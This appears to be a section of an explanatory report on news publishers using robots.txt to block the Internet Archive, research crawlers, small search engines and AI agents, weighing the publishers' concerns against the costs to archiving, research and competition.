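Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Archive to get articles they can't collect directly. Guardian staff checked the newspaper's access logs and found that the Archive visited often, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, worried most about the Archive's API, which lets other software request its material automatically. According to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, he called the API "an obvious place" for AI companies to connect their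 machines, but considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky because its data is less well organised.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. But publishers might not know if this had happened, because the copying would appear in the Internet Archive's logs and not in their own.

Publishers also block bots to protect their paywalls, a reason that probably matters more to a company like Dow Jones. An archived copy with the full text can let people read an article without paying. The Financial Times refuses any bot that tries to copy its subscriber-only articles, including the Internet Archive's. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) adds that publishers want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies as training data. That will be harder if buyers think they can get the same articles free from a library.

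Graham replies that the Archive is "collateral damage". It limits bulk downloads, works with Cloudflare to monitor bots, and limits the collections to scholarship and research in its terms. He thinks the danger comes from AI companies taking material out of the Archive, which the Archive can control, and not from the Archive saving it. He therefore calls the publishers' reason for blocking its crawlers "unfounded", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

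His distinction is sound, but "unfounded" is too strong. A publisher that lets the Archive save its pages has to trust the Archive's controls, and AI companies have a strong incentive to bypass them. A better conclusion from his argument is that publishers can limit access to copies without preventing anyone from making them. For example, the Archive could save a newspaper's articles now but wait some years before opening them to the public. The Guardian has worked with the Archive on its limits, which shows that publishers and the Archive can negotiate.

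A robots.txt rule is a request that bots not make new copies of a site. It doesn't delete old copies, though it may hide them, as in the *Healthcare Advocates* case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, therefore overstates the rule's effect when it warns that publishers who shut the Archive out are "erasing the historical record". But EFF is right that the Archive doesn't build commercial AI systems, and that publishers are hurting it in their fight with companies that do.

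### Does the Journal's list include the Archive?

Published accounts don't make clear whether Dow Jones allows the Internet Archive's bots. Deck mentions the Wayback Machine's bots as an example of traditional bots, but doesn't say whether any are among the 60-odd on the Journal's list. A reader can check the Journal's robots.txt file for a name such as archive.org_bot. If none of the Archive's bots are listed, the default disallows them.

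Around the time they first blocked AI bots, MarketWatch and two other News Corp sites, the New York Post and The Sun's US site, added robots.txt entries for what Zhao and Berman call archival crawlers, including ia_archiver and omgili. The entries are weak evidence that News Corp wanted to limit archiving, since Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use ia_archiver, and omgili is the Webz.io bot that collects data for sale. They provide little information about the list Dow Jones wrote in 2026.

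The local newspapers had to name one of the Archive's bots to block it. Under a default disallow, a publisher can block the Archive just by forgetting to add it to the allowlist, much as People Inc. forgot its own email systems.

### Researchers and new search engines

Researchers face the same problem with less bargaining power. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, lists work that depends on crawling and scraping, such as finding security flaws, investigating discrimination and comparing prices for shoppers. She accepts that AI bots can strain websites and that publishers have understandable financial worries. But a rule against all unlisted bots treats a university project that reads 500 pages the same as a company that copies the whole site to resell it.

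Zhao and Berman's own study depended on automated collection. They took old robots.txt files and details of page structure from the HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built, and used Wayback Machine data to count publishers' pages. A publisher that disallows all bots still has to let them read robots.txt, so later researchers could date its policy, but they would have a harder time studying how its pages changed.

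A new search engine needs far more pages than a researcher does, and it may struggle to qualify for a publisher's list of allowed bots. Reuters, for example, admits bots that bring it readers, but a search engine can't send readers to articles it hasn't indexed, and a small one sends few even after indexing them. Google and Microsoft never had to apply this way because they built their indexes when publishers admitted search crawlers by default.

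So far the effect is small, because few publishers disallow all bots. A new search engine that obeys every robots.txt file can still crawl most news sites, but it would miss the Journal and Reuters, and people who search for financial news would notice. It could buy results from a larger search engine, but then it would depend on a company it wants to compete with. It could also ignore robots.txt. EFF argues that making material searchable is a well-established fair use, but that argument helps only an operator willing to crawl a site against the publisher's request.

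Publishers could reduce these losses at little expense by putting a contact address in robots.txt and admitting small search engines and research projects for a trial period, with a limit on how many pages each may open. In published remarks, Evans invites companies to negotiate and form partnerships with Dow Jones but doesn't mention any arrangement for operators that can't pay.

### AI agents in autumn 2026

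Other kinds of website have started to block AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or buying shoes for a user. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (October 2026) quotes a report in The Verge that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Users reported that agents from OpenAI, xAI and Instinct couldn't use Amazon either. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. Some users said that agents had also stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, though neither company had confirmed a block.

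The companies have different reasons. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab, which hold customers' money, cite security. Yelp admits only agents whose operators pay for its data, which is much closer to Dow Jones's policy.

Some retailers have chosen to allow agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. A shop earns money from a sale whether a person or an agent places the order, but a free news site earns nothing from an agent that reads an article and skips the ads, so it has less reason to let agents in.

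Subscriptions complicate this for Dow Jones. A subscriber might ask an agent to log in to the Journal each morning and summarise the news about one company. Dow Jones loses no sale that day, because the subscriber has already paid. But the text passes through an AI company that may have no licence, and a reader who sees only summaries may eventually decide that the subscription isn't worth the price.

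The default rule in robots.txt disallows any unlisted agent, even one working for a paying reader. An agent that operates an ordinary browser may never check the file, and the Journal's servers may not be able to distinguish it from a person. Agents that identify themselves are the most likely to obey, so the subscribers who lose a convenience will mostly be customers of companies that respect robots.txt.
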